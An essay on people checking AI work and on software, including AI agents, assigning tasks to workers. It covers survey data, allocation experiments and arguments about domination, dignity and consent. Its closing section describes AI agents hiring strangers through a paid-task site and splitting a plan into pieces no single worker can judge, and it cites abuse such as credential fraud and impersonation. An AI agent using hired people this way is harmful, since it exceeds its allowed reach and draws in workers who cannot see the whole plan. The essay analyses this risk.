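# Human review of AI work, and whether AI should assign tasks to people

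## People checking AI work, and AI directing people

AI enters paid work in two ways. In the first, an AI system produces something, such as a letter, a translation or a piece of code, and a person checks it. This works only if the checking catches errors. In the second, software decides what a person should do next and tells them to do it. This raises questions about how much authority the software has, who answers for its decisions, and what kind of job remains for the person it directs.

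An everyday example of people checking AI work is a clerk at a housing association who asks a language model, an AI that generates text, to draft a reply to a tenant with a broken boiler. She must approve the reply before it goes to the tenant, so she reads the draft, corrects a date, removes a promise the landlord cannot keep, and then sends it.

A courier who delivers meals by bicycle is an example of AI directing people. Her phone shows the restaurant, the customer's address and the time she has, and no human dispatcher picked the order. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) opens with an invented courier like her, whose app times her deliveries and displays her rating. One morning the app shows a message that her account has been restricted for "violating platform rules". The message does not name the rules, and she has nobody to ask.

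The clerk is a *human in the loop*, which means that the AI's output or decision takes effect only after a person approves it. A *human on the loop* watches the AI act and can step in. The clerk would be on the loop if the housing association let the model send its own replies while she read the sent letters and corrected the bad ones. If she stopped checking for an afternoon, tenants would then receive letters with any errors uncorrected, whereas under the current arrangement they would wait for their letters. In both arrangements she is the *reviewer*, the person who checks an AI's output or decision before or after it takes effect.

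The courier works under *algorithmic management*, which is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. The term therefore includes a program that fills a hospital rota by fixed rules and one that records when people clock in. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the term similarly, as software that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers traditionally carried out.

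The software seldom fully replaces those managers. The paper *Algorithmic Management* describes most cases as a mixture of human and software control. Scheduling tools tend to depend on managers' input, and even delivery platforms and warehouses employ supervisors.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email or payments. An *AI manager* is an AI agent that assigns tasks to people and may also hire, assess or recommend dismissing them. An ordinary dispatch program is neither, because it repeatedly matches orders to couriers and will not email a restaurant's owner about frequent delays unless someone programmed it to.

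Managers directed workers by calculation before there were computers. In a 1911 book, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out what he called scientific management. Managers were to time each task, work out the best way to do it and give the worker written instructions, which moved planning from the shop floor to an office. A century later, ride-hailing companies such as Uber used software for much of what the office had done. The app chose the driver for each trip, and passengers' ratings replaced some of the supervision. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) reported that researchers had observed algorithmic management mainly in the gig economy, where an app hands out jobs one at a time. By 2024 it was also common in conventional firms. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a law for work through digital platforms, does not cover those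 firms. Language-model agents are the newest stage. A dispatch program picks from options its designers foresaw, whereas an agent can write a new instruction in plain English, send it, read the reply and change the plan. A language model has managed human staff at a shop called Andon Market.

### Four steps of authority

"Software directs people" can describe a helpful list of suggestions or a sacking. A scale of four steps keeps the cases apart:

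1. The AI suggests tasks, and the worker decides whether to take any of them up.
2. The AI assigns tasks, and the worker may refuse them without penalty.
3. The AI assigns tasks, and refusal has consequences, such as a lower rating or fewer shifts.
4. The AI disciplines or dismisses.

A system's place on the scale depends on what happens to workers who refuse a task, rather than on the wording they see on the screen. An app may call every job an "offer" and still be at step three if couriers who decline a few get worse offers the next day. Couriers may be unable to tell, because nothing visible happens when they decline. An employer considering such a system can ask the vendor whether the software records refusals and how that record affects later job offers.

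The same system can be at different steps for different decisions. A warehouse program might assign picking work at step three but only suggest to a supervisor which workers need training.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI has reached step four, because a person usually signs the warning or the dismissal. Suppose an AI recommends dismissing someone and a manager decides. If the manager looks into the case and would sometimes say no, the manager has dismissed the worker and the AI has not reached step four. The AI has reached it if the manager approves every recommendation unread, even if the decision is officially the manager's. That manager is a human in the loop just as the clerk was, but is approving the loss of someone's job rather than a letter about a boiler.

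Ordinary workers can also be in both arrangements at once. For example, a routing program at a phone company might send a customer-service worker a customer's message with a reply that a language model has drafted. She corrects or approves the draft, and the program sends her another. She can stop any reply, but the software decides which replies she checks and in what order. If it also sets a target for messages per hour, it roughly determines how long she can spend reading each one, so her value as a reviewer depends on that target.

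Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, warn that employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes people more efficient, even where workers spend considerable time checking unreliable results and correcting errors. They present this as a risk and do not quantify it. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs’ perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with representatives of 20 small and medium-sized digital firms in 12 EU countries, offers some support for the premise that checking takes real effort. Subscriptions to AI tools were usually cheap, but the firms also had to cover the costs of checking output, testing, training and maintenance. None of the 20 reported that AI had made the company more profitable. Employers who set targets based only on drafting speed fail to account for the time spent checking.

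### How common the two arrangements are

The most detailed count of algorithmic management comes from the survey behind the paper by Milanez and colleagues. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The researchers sampled by firm size and sector and weighted the answers to make them representative.

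Adoption was highest in the United States, at 90% of firms, according to the OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* France followed with 81%, then Germany and Spain with 78% each and Italy with 76%. Japan was far behind at 40%.

A firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one of 15 kinds of tool. Four instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules or assigning clients. Seven monitor workers, in ways that range from logging working time to tracking location, fatigue or the tone of phone calls. The remaining four evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, penalizing poor performance or keeping a leaderboard. Adoption varies widely across the 15 kinds.

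| Share of firms with at least one tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The American row looks odd because the figures barely vary from one kind of tool to the next. More than three-quarters of the American managers also reported ten or more of the 15 tools. Some may have said yes too readily on the telephone, but the managers did distinguish between some tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a reading of the same survey by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, reports that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations and messages, against 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan. Even if the 90% figure is somewhat too high,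 the gap between the United States and Europe in the more intrusive tools is probably real.

None of these figures measures the share of firms in which AI gives orders. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock could count. The 15 categories also don't distinguish tasks that workers may freely decline from tasks that have negative consequences if declined, so the survey can't be used to place firms at step one, two or three of the scale. The category closest to step four is tools that sanction poor performance, which 14% of firms across the six countries had, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. Even the tools that sanction poor performance may only support a manager's decision.

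The managers' worries are perhaps the more useful finding for anyone deciding whether to adopt such a system. Of the managers whose firms used the tools, 64% reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong. Twenty-seven percent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. The United States had both the most tools and the largest share of worried managers.

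Yet 60% of managers said that the tools had improved their own decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. Both results can be true, because a manager can make better decisions on most days and still not know who is responsible for a bad one. Both are also managers' accounts of their own workplaces, and people tend to judge their own decisions kindly. The complaints about accountability are therefore more telling than the praise, since the managers who made them had little to gain by it.

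Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the software, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, so many of the worried managers must work in firms that already have one. 63% of firms said they consult workers, but TUAC notes that they mainly consult managers, so consultation often leaves out the workers whom the software directs.

A newer poll gives a lower figure. On 14 October 2026, the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a short survey of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps". According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42% of them already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The question combined AI use with algorithmic management, which the OECD kept separate. The 42% would therefore include a firm that had a customer chatbot but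 no software directing staff. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, followed by performance and productivity monitoring at 36%, while 30% named logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports those last three percentages as shares of the 42% of firms that already use the tools. They could hardly be shares of all firms, since 47% is more than 42%. Monitoring by software therefore happens in about 15% of the surveyed companies (36% of 42%). The line beneath the headline of Aloisi and De Stefano's article contrasts employers who distrust AI for staffing decisions with the 42% who "already use it", so a reader could wrongly conclude that 42% use it for staffing.

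However, some 49% of the companies said they do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about their workforce. Most (90%) said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Smaller European firms therefore normally keep a human in the loop, at least nominally. But 61% of companies said that AI helps them decide, and the poll does not show how closely people check the software's recommendations.

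The OECD's 79% average for four European countries and the Eurobarometer's 42% come from surveys of different firms with different questions, so the gap does not mean that use has fallen. The OECD surveyed firms with at least 20 employees, including large ones, and counted a firm if it used any one tool from a long list. The Eurobarometer surveyed mostly smaller companies across the EU and asked about a broader but vaguer category.

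Surveys of workers produce different numbers because they count people instead of firms. The Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that about a quarter worked under algorithmic management and 37% said their employer tracks their working hours. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) puts the share who use AI tools at work at 30%, which is a rough upper limit on the share who check AI work, at least where workers use the tools themselves. The most common uses were writing and translation, as in the housing clerk's case. The 30% figure doesn't measure how many of those workers check the text properly before it goes out.

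Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, asks workers to what extent a computer program does specific managerial tasks in their job. Its *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts those who answer "to a large extent" or "to some extent", in a survey with more than 36,600 interviews in 35 countries. This count misses any software that workers do not know about. Managers' answers overstate use, because a firm counts as an adopter if a single department installs a single tool. Estimates of a quarter of workers and four-fifths of firms can therefore both be roughly right.

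Software still directs people most heavily in platform work. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority of people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. Three-quarters of them reported that their time was constantly tracked, two-thirds that their communications were monitored, and half that their screens were surveilled.

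## How software matches people to tasks, and how well it does it

Advocates of letting software assign work usually argue that it matches people to tasks better and faster than a busy manager does, and that it applies the same rule to everyone. Whether they are right depends on what the software calculates and what information it has.

### From a goal to an assignment

Suppose a canteen has to be ready for lunch. The first step is to split this goal into tasks, such as restocking the fridges, wiping down the tables and cleaning out the food-waste bins. The software then needs estimates of who can do each task and how long they take, which might come from records of earlier shifts. It compares the possible allocations and picks the one that scores best on its *objective*, the quantity its designers want to minimize or maximize. It sends each worker a task, records how long the work took, and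 corrects its estimates for the next day.

Say the canteen has three workers, A, B and C, who each do one task a day. The program has these estimates, in minutes:

| Worker | Task 1 (fridges) | Task 2 (tables) | Task 3 (bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 18 | 21 |

Three people can divide three tasks in six ways:

| Fridges | Tables | Bins | Total minutes | Longest single task |
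|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | C | 47 | 21 |
| B | C | A | 50 | 20 |
| A | B | C | 51 | 21 |
| C | B | A | 55 | 20 |
| A | C | B | 58 | 30 |
| C | A | B | 59 | 30 |

If the objective is to minimize total time, the program picks the 47-minute allocation, in which C cleans the bins. A is faster than C at every task, including the bins, but swapping their tasks would save one minute on the bins and add four on the tables. C therefore gets the bins every day as long as the estimates stay the same. This happens without a manager choosing C for the dirtiest job, because the objective includes only the time each task takes.

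A different objective changes who cleans the bins. If all three people start together and the canteen can't open until they have all finished, the manager may care about the time taken by the longest task instead of the total time. Two allocations reduce that to 20 minutes, and both give the bins to A, who would then clean them every day so that the canteen could open one minute earlier.

A manager who finds either result unfair can alternate the two fastest allocations, so that C cleans the bins one day and A the next. This averages 48.5 minutes, 1.5 more than the minimum. Adding B to the rotation takes longer because B is slow at the bins. The fastest allocation with B on the bins takes 58 minutes, so a three-day rotation averages about 51.7. The program can calculate these times, but a person has to decide whether a fairer rotation is worth the extra minutes.

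The manager can also write that decision into the objective by adding penalty minutes when someone gets the bins two days in a row. A two-minute penalty changes nothing, because giving C the bins again scores 49, still lower than the alternative's 50. A four-minute penalty raises the score to 51, and the program starts to alternate. If a vendor promises that its software "takes fairness into account", the employer should ask how much weight fairness has, since a small weight may have no effect.

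Updating the estimates creates new problems. C does the bins every day and gets faster, while the estimate for A goes out of date, so the program becomes less and less likely to pick A. C also has a reason to dawdle, because once C's recorded time passes 24 minutes, the second allocation becomes the fastest and A gets the bins. A program that records only times can't tell dawdling from a day when the bins were unusually full.

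### Optimisers and language models

The canteen program is an *optimiser*, a program that searches a defined set of options for the one with the best score. Larger optimisers do the same with more constraints. Ten workers can be matched to ten tasks in about 3.6 million ways, so the program needs a method that finds the best match, or at least a good one, without listing them all. Anyone who has the estimates and the objective can check the answer.

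A language-model agent, which writes its own instructions, can also split a vague goal such as "get ready for the inspection" into tasks that nobody listed beforehand. The results depend partly on how clearly it writes. The January 2026 essay *AI & Humans*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a research tool from the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent assigns searches to other AI agents. The lead agent's instructions should give a clear objective, the expected output, guidance on tools, and limits. If the objective and format are unclear, the other agents may return irrelevant results or results that don't fit together. Anthropic also found that such teams did badly at work with many dependencies between agents. These lessons come from AI workers, and it is uncertain how far they apply to people.

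Dependencies also caused delays in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which tested manager agents built on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, in 20 simulated workflows with human and AI workers. One version read the whole workflow at the start and assigned every task to the worker whose skills seemed to fit best. Another reasoned about its next action at each step. In workflows that needed many actions, such as an airline launch, assigning everything at the start achieved clearly higher goal completion and reduced the stalls in which later tasks had to wait for a simulated human to finish. An agent is supposed to have an advantage over a dispatch program because it can change the plan as work proceeds, but with GPT-5 this ability did not yet improve results in these workflows.

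The objective is also harder to find in a language model. In the canteen, somebody wrote it down, but an agent told to "assign the work sensibly" has to weigh speed against everything else, and no file records how much weight it gives to each.

To measure such weights, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, had 800 people and 21 language models play a manager. For each project, the manager chose between an AI and a human worker, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work. In the first experiment, with 200 of the people, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy. The worker's feelings counted for more when the worker would dislike the project than when they would like it. The other 600 people also learned how much was at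 stake. For them, it took about 3 points of enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy at low stakes, and about 6 at high stakes.

Most of the models also traded some accuracy for enjoyment, but 13 of the 21 did so at a significantly different rate from people. The models reacted more strongly than people to the stakes. On low-stakes projects, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. On high-stakes projects, 19 gave it less, and five never put it ahead of accuracy. An employer that switches to another model, or starts describing projects as "critical", could therefore unintentionally change who gets the unpleasant work. The choices were hypothetical and were between a person and an AI, not between colleagues. Still, the results are a good reason for employers to state how much weight accuracy and enjoyment should get, or to use the language model to write the messages and an optimiser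 to allocate the tasks.

### Dividing work between people and an AI

Some of the clearest evidence that software can assign tasks well comes from experiments in which people and an AI divided up photographs to classify. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, recruited 449 people online and asked them to sort 100 photographs into ten categories. An image-recognition AI classified the same photographs.

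| Who classified the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could hand photographs to people | 87.0% |

When the AI's confidence score for an answer was below people's average accuracy, it passed the photograph to a person. This worked because people could often recognise what the AI could not. When people chose which photographs to delegate to the AI, they would have done better to delegate all of them. They delegated the difficult photographs more or less at random, apparently because they could not tell which ones they would get wrong.

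Advice helped participants only a little. In a second experiment, with 453 people, the researchers told one group to hand over to the AI every photograph they were not certain about, and automated this step for another group. The automatic version raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over ordinary delegation, but neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. Participants largely followed the advice, so distrust of the AI doesn't explain the result.

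The AI did not assign work to anyone in the first experiment. Participants in the last group classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. The 87% therefore shows a better division of labour, but not how people behave when an AI assigns their work.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) had 196 people each label 20 distorted pictures. Their AI had learned from earlier human answers which pictures people tend to get right, and it gave people the pictures they were more likely than it was to label correctly. One group knew that the AI had chosen their pictures. A second group got pictures from the same selection but didn't know the AI had chosen them, and a third got random pictures.

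The informed group labelled 84.5% of its pictures correctly, the uninformed group 83.7%, and the group with random pictures 67.1%. The AI would have correctly labelled only 60% of the pictures it passed on. Over the whole set, the people and the AI together had an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. Satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.65 and 3.62 in the two groups with selected pictures and 3.35 in the group with random pictures.

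Knowing that an AI had assigned the work made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from which pictures people were given. Hemmer and colleagues attribute it partly to confidence, because people who got suitable pictures felt more able to do the task. But much of the higher accuracy must come from people getting pictures they find easier. One of the three satisfaction questions also asked participants how satisfied they were with their own performance, and easier pictures would raise that score.

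An AI that shares a job with people may leave them the harder cases. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a telemarketing experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 sales agents, some of whom had a chatbot to do the first part of the job. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers, leaving those agents with the harder cases. Skilled agents benefited, while less skilled ones took longer to complete their tasks.

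The two photograph experiments are also old by the standards of AI, and their exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Where an AI is better than people at nearly every case, passing work to them improves results less. The finding that people delegate badly has held up only in part. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), another review, cites evidence that teams do better when people can see where the AI tends to make mistakes. The participants in the 2018 experiment knew only the AI's overall accuracy. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that results may depend more on whether a task suits the AI than on poor decisions about what to delegate. An employer who wants staff to choose what to delegate to an AI should therefore at least show them its record on each kind of task.

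### How workers respond to assignment by software

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had each of 24 participants assemble a Lego model three times with a robot and a human assistant. In one round the participant allocated all the tasks, in another the participant chose only their own, and in another the robot's scheduling program allocated everything. The program used times from a training round and tried to keep the largest individual workload as small as possible.

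| Who allocated the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 |

The program saved almost five minutes of planning, and the team then assembled the model about 11% faster. Participants who had a say in the assignments gave themselves over 10% more work than the program gave them, which may have slowed the team.

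Participants were most willing to work again with the robot that allocated everything, although the researchers had expected them to like the shared arrangement best. One called planning for three "a headache". Others disagreed, and one wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed. Each round took about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would still welcome the robot's plans after a year, when losing control might matter more to them than being spared the planning.

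*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. For 15 days in 2019, workers received their lists of products to collect from either a machine or a human distributor. There were 50 workers, according to Olin Blog (2021). Those who got their lists from the machine considered the process fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and worked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The researchers found much the same in a second experiment with different warehouse workers.

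The machine and the human distributor used the same rule to assign the lists, so none of the gain can have come from better matching. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes it to the workers' belief that the algorithm was fair, whatever its actual results. This is evidence for the consistency argument, because a machine can't favor its friends on the shift and workers seem to value that. But the benefit may not last if workers find that the software keeps giving the worst lists to the same people, as the consistent rule that gave C the bins every day did.

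Later research has not settled how general this effect is. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that findings on AI management differ. The studies that found higher productivity involved workers who valued consistency and impartiality, particularly those who expected a human manager to be biased. Software may therefore help most where the previous manager had favourites.

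### When the software lacks local knowledge

A recent experiment in Peru changed who got which task. In 2023 the country's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, had a backlog of cases against companies, and a case lapsed if the agency did not finish it by a legal deadline. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) followed 1,405 cases and 95 legal analysts. Managers assigned cases as usual to 39 randomly chosen analysts, and an optimiser assigned cases to the other 56.

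The optimiser tried to maximise output within each analyst's capacity. It used the complexity of each case, the expected time for each legal stage and the risk that the case would lapse. The agency generated 100 candidate allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity.

Actual productivity was, if anything, lower. Analysts in the experiment finished about 40% of cases by the end of the year. Assignment by the optimiser cut the chance of finishing a case on time by about five percentage points, or roughly 40 of the 833 cases on its lists. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so greater care does not seem to explain the slower work.

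The evidence for this loss is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.07, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Without statistical adjustment for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the result was not significant at all. The experiment is stronger evidence against the large gain the agency was hoping for than it is for a loss.

The likely explanation is that managers knew things about their staff that the database did not contain, such as who wrote well, who knew the law of a particular industry and who was reliable under pressure. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case. When the optimiser assigned it, the difference was three points. Most of the shortfall was in complex cases, though that result was also only weakly significant. In the canteen example, this would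 be like giving the optimiser a table with the same time for A, B and C on each task, so that it could not identify the best match.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the software. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the optimiser, so the program filled lists for people nobody could identify. Managers had fewer analysts to assign work to than usual and may have taken more care over each. The optimiser might have done better with good data on skills, or if managers could have corrected its lists.

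The same software did help when it only suggested completion dates. Showing these dates on analysts' lists for a random selection of cases raised on-time completion by about four percentage points. The benefit appeared mainly among analysts whose managers had assigned their cases, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Suggested dates are easy to add and still let managers use what they know when assigning cases, so an employer could reasonably try them before automating assignment.

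Managers lack some information too, because workers may not tell them which tasks they like. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that these preferences affect which allocation is best. Asking workers for their preferences doesn't automatically raise output. In *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026), the effect of assigning tasks by preference depends mainly on how preferences relate to productivity. If B is the only canteen worker who doesn't mind doing the bins, giving B that job makes everyone happier but adds 11 minutes of work a day.

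### Who gets the benefit

How much an employer gains also depends on the manager whom the software replaces. Chicago Booth Review's *What Leaders Can Do That Technology Can’t*, from August 2026, reports on a study of two retail chains by Robert Metcalfe, Alexandre Sollaci and Chad Syverson. They estimated that replacing a manager near the bottom of the range with one near the top would make a store 22% to 82% more productive. Good managers also motivated people and hired better, so assignment accounts for only part of the difference. But with differences that large, the same program could easily improve on one manager's assignments and do worse than another's.

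A company-wide average would hide this. An employer can copy OEFA's method by letting software assign the work of some randomly chosen staff for a few months while managers assign everyone else's, and comparing the results for each manager. The comparison should use finished work, because the projected figures come from the same estimates that may be wrong.

Even where software saves time, workers may not benefit. The main finding of the 2025 pay experiment, as its title indicates, is that people with an AI manager accept lower pay without losing motivation, so an employer could save on wages as well as time. This makes efficiency a weaker argument from the worker's side, apart from the moral question of whether a machine should give people orders. In the canteen, the employer who refuses to alternate the tasks saves an average of 1.5 minutes a day, while C cleans the bins twice as often.

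## Whether a machine should be allowed to give people orders

C may object to taking orders from a program even if it is right that the canteen opens sooner when C cleans the bins. Philosophers and AI researchers have given five main arguments against letting AI direct people. They argue that workers cannot contest its power, that it cannot respect them, that many workers are in no position to consent, that it could use workers to do harm, and that people in general could lose influence over the institutions they live in. These arguments apply at different levels of authority, and some also count against human bosses.

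### Power that workers cannot contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody *dominates* them, meaning that nobody has power over them that they cannot control. Such power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, illustrates this in her Tanner Lectures with the favourites of an absolute monarch. These favourites have money and do much as they please, but the monarch can throw them into a dungeon on a whim.

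Anderson finds the same lack of freedom at work. Under what she calls *private government*, superiors can give people orders and punish disobedience, and they treat the reasons as none of their subordinates' business. She thinks most American workplaces fit this description, and she compares being fired to exile. Workers don't elect or remove their managers, managers don't have to consult them about orders, and workers can take complaints to court only in a few narrowly defined cases.

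*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad, 2022) applies the idea to delivery and ride-hailing apps. It defines an employer as dominating a worker if the employer can interfere with the worker's choices in ways the worker cannot control. Attaching a penalty to an option counts as interference, even if the worker can still choose it. A courier who loses rating points for declining an order can still decline, but the app has made that option worse. Such a penalty separates step three of the scale from step two. The argument against the app is that it is wrong to put people under power they cannot contest, and software that penalises refusal at the employer's discretion does that.

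Human bosses also dominate people, as Anderson argued, and Muldoon and Raekstad accept this. In their account, owners and managers dominate workers through the software, and would still do so if it ran without human intervention, because they chose to install it and they keep it running.

They do argue that apps make the domination worse. Companies can withhold information a worker needs. Uber, for example, showed drivers a passenger's rating but not the destination before they accepted a trip. A human supervisor can only watch and interfere so often, whereas an app can change the pay for each job in real time. The courier also has no supervisor to talk to, so she can't negotiate the small concessions people usually get from a human boss. If she writes to the company, she often gets a template reply.

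An employer could fix most of these problems and keep the software. CoopCycle, a federation of worker-owned delivery firms, uses dispatch software that matches couriers with orders by location, much as the commercial apps do. Because the couriers own the firms, they can decide together what the program should optimise and how long a delivery may take. Christiaens (2024) favours such cooperatives but warns that they face serious challenges as a realistic alternative to the commercial platforms. Few firms of any size could do without someone giving orders. In *How employers rule our lives*, an IPPR interview, Anderson herself calls hierarchical management "pretty inescapable for modern production".

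I think the domination argument is strong at steps three and four, but it supports giving workers a say and a way to appeal, and a human boss who offers neither is no improvement on a machine.

 

At step two, the answer depends on who controls the rule against penalising refusals. If the employer can drop the rule without asking anyone, workers are still under its power in Pettit's sense, even though nobody has lost a rating point yet. A contract or law that stopped the employer from dropping the rule would change that.

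### Reasons and reciprocity

According to the dignity argument, giving someone orders respects them only if whoever gives the orders can understand that person's reasons and owe them something in return. When a courier's bicycle chain snaps, she can call a human dispatcher and explain. He may refuse her an extra ten minutes, but he knows what it is like to be stuck, and he may feel that he owes her a favour next week. A machine can't understand her reasons or owe her anything, so on this view it treats her as a component. The social scientist Jenny Wesche described a similar view to The Journalist's Resource, saying that technology philosophers deny that algorithms can be leaders because algorithms are not legal persons, have no moral feelings and cannot suffer sanctions.

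Vredenburgh gives a more precise version in *Freedom at Work*. She argues that explanations of algorithmic decisions have value apart from any practical benefit, because people need to understand the institutions central to their lives to decide what attitude to take towards them. If C doesn't know why the bins come round every day, C can't tell whether to resent it, bargain over it or accept it.

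Software can sometimes meet Vredenburgh's demand better than a manager can. The canteen program has an exact reason for its allocation, that the next-fastest one takes three minutes longer, while a manager may have only habit. A language model is less dependable here because it can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it chose.

Human managers also fail to treat people as people. *The Bad Boss Theory of AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sam, defines a bad boss as one who sees employees as replaceable cogs. It contrasts American car factories of the 1970s, where managers could discipline a worker for raising a problem outside their own task, with Japanese ones, also run by people, where any worker could pull an "andon cord" and stop the whole line.

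Having a human manager doesn't guarantee that someone will answer for a decision either. *Trust the System* (Blog of the APA, 2026), by the philosopher Orlando Lazar, quotes Faizal Dualeh on how his manager at an Amazon warehouse dismissed him: "We didn't fire you, the machine fired you". The manager gave a reason, that Dualeh was working below the required rate, but no one would take responsibility for the decision.

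Taking orders from a machine is also arguably less demeaning than taking them from a human superior. Niko Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* suggests that several political ideals, such as democracy and treating like cases alike, rest on "claims against inferiority". If what people mind about hierarchy is standing beneath another person, an order from a program might bother them less. Experimental results are mixed. *AI and jobs* describes five studies in which people reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management, including in live sessions with a manager built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In another experiment, online workers managed by an AI did not differ significantly from those with a human manager in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. GPT-3 was much clumsier than current models, which may explain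 some of the negative emotions but perhaps not the loss of status.

The dignity argument has little force at steps one and two. Drivers follow a satnav's directions without feeling insulted, and they can ignore them. The argument matters at step three when a worker has a good reason to refuse that the software can't take into account, such as the broken chain. It is strongest at step four, because someone about to lose their income should be able to put their case to a person who can change the decision. Fritts and Cabrera examine a related worry among human-resources staff, that algorithms dehumanise hiring, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*.

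### Consent from people who cannot afford to refuse

A worker's agreement to the job answers both objections only if the worker could have refused without unbearable hardship, and many can't. Anderson points out that most people who leave a bad workplace can only move to another one run in much the same way. Platform workers can't freely refuse single tasks either. According to Platform.coop's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, workers who reject too many offers get lower reputation scores and then fewer chances to earn.

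Anderson and her critics disagree about how many workers are in this position. EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘* reviews their dispute as part of a project that starts from the view that workers and employers have unequal bargaining power. The answer surely varies by place and trade. A nurse in a town short of nurses can turn down a hospital whose rota software she dislikes, while a recent migrant who delivers food may be unable to find other work.

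Weak consent is a problem with low-paid work in general, though. The migrant courier didn't freely choose to work at night or in the rain either, and banning her employer's app without offering her another job would leave her with one fewer option. The argument therefore gives little support to a ban. But because her consent is weak, her employer can't use it to justify a penalty at step three or an unexplained dismissal at step four.

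It also makes step two less reassuring than it seems. A courier paid by the delivery loses the fee whenever she declines one, even if the app never penalizes her for declining, so she can use her right to refuse only as far as she can afford to lose the money.

### AI agents that hire strangers

The three arguments so far concern harm to the worker, while the safety argument concerns harm that the worker might unknowingly help to cause. An AI agent with no body can still act in the physical world if it can pay people. If each person does one small piece of a plan, none of them can judge the whole plan.

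AI agents can already hire people through a site called RentAHuman. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when the supply was running low.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 paid tasks on the site and traced 99 to software channels that an agent could use. They also identified six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation. Their findings show that agents have a way to post tasks and that people misuse the site, but not that AI agents planned the abuse. Two-thirds of the tasks did not come through those channels, and a person may have planned a task that software posted.

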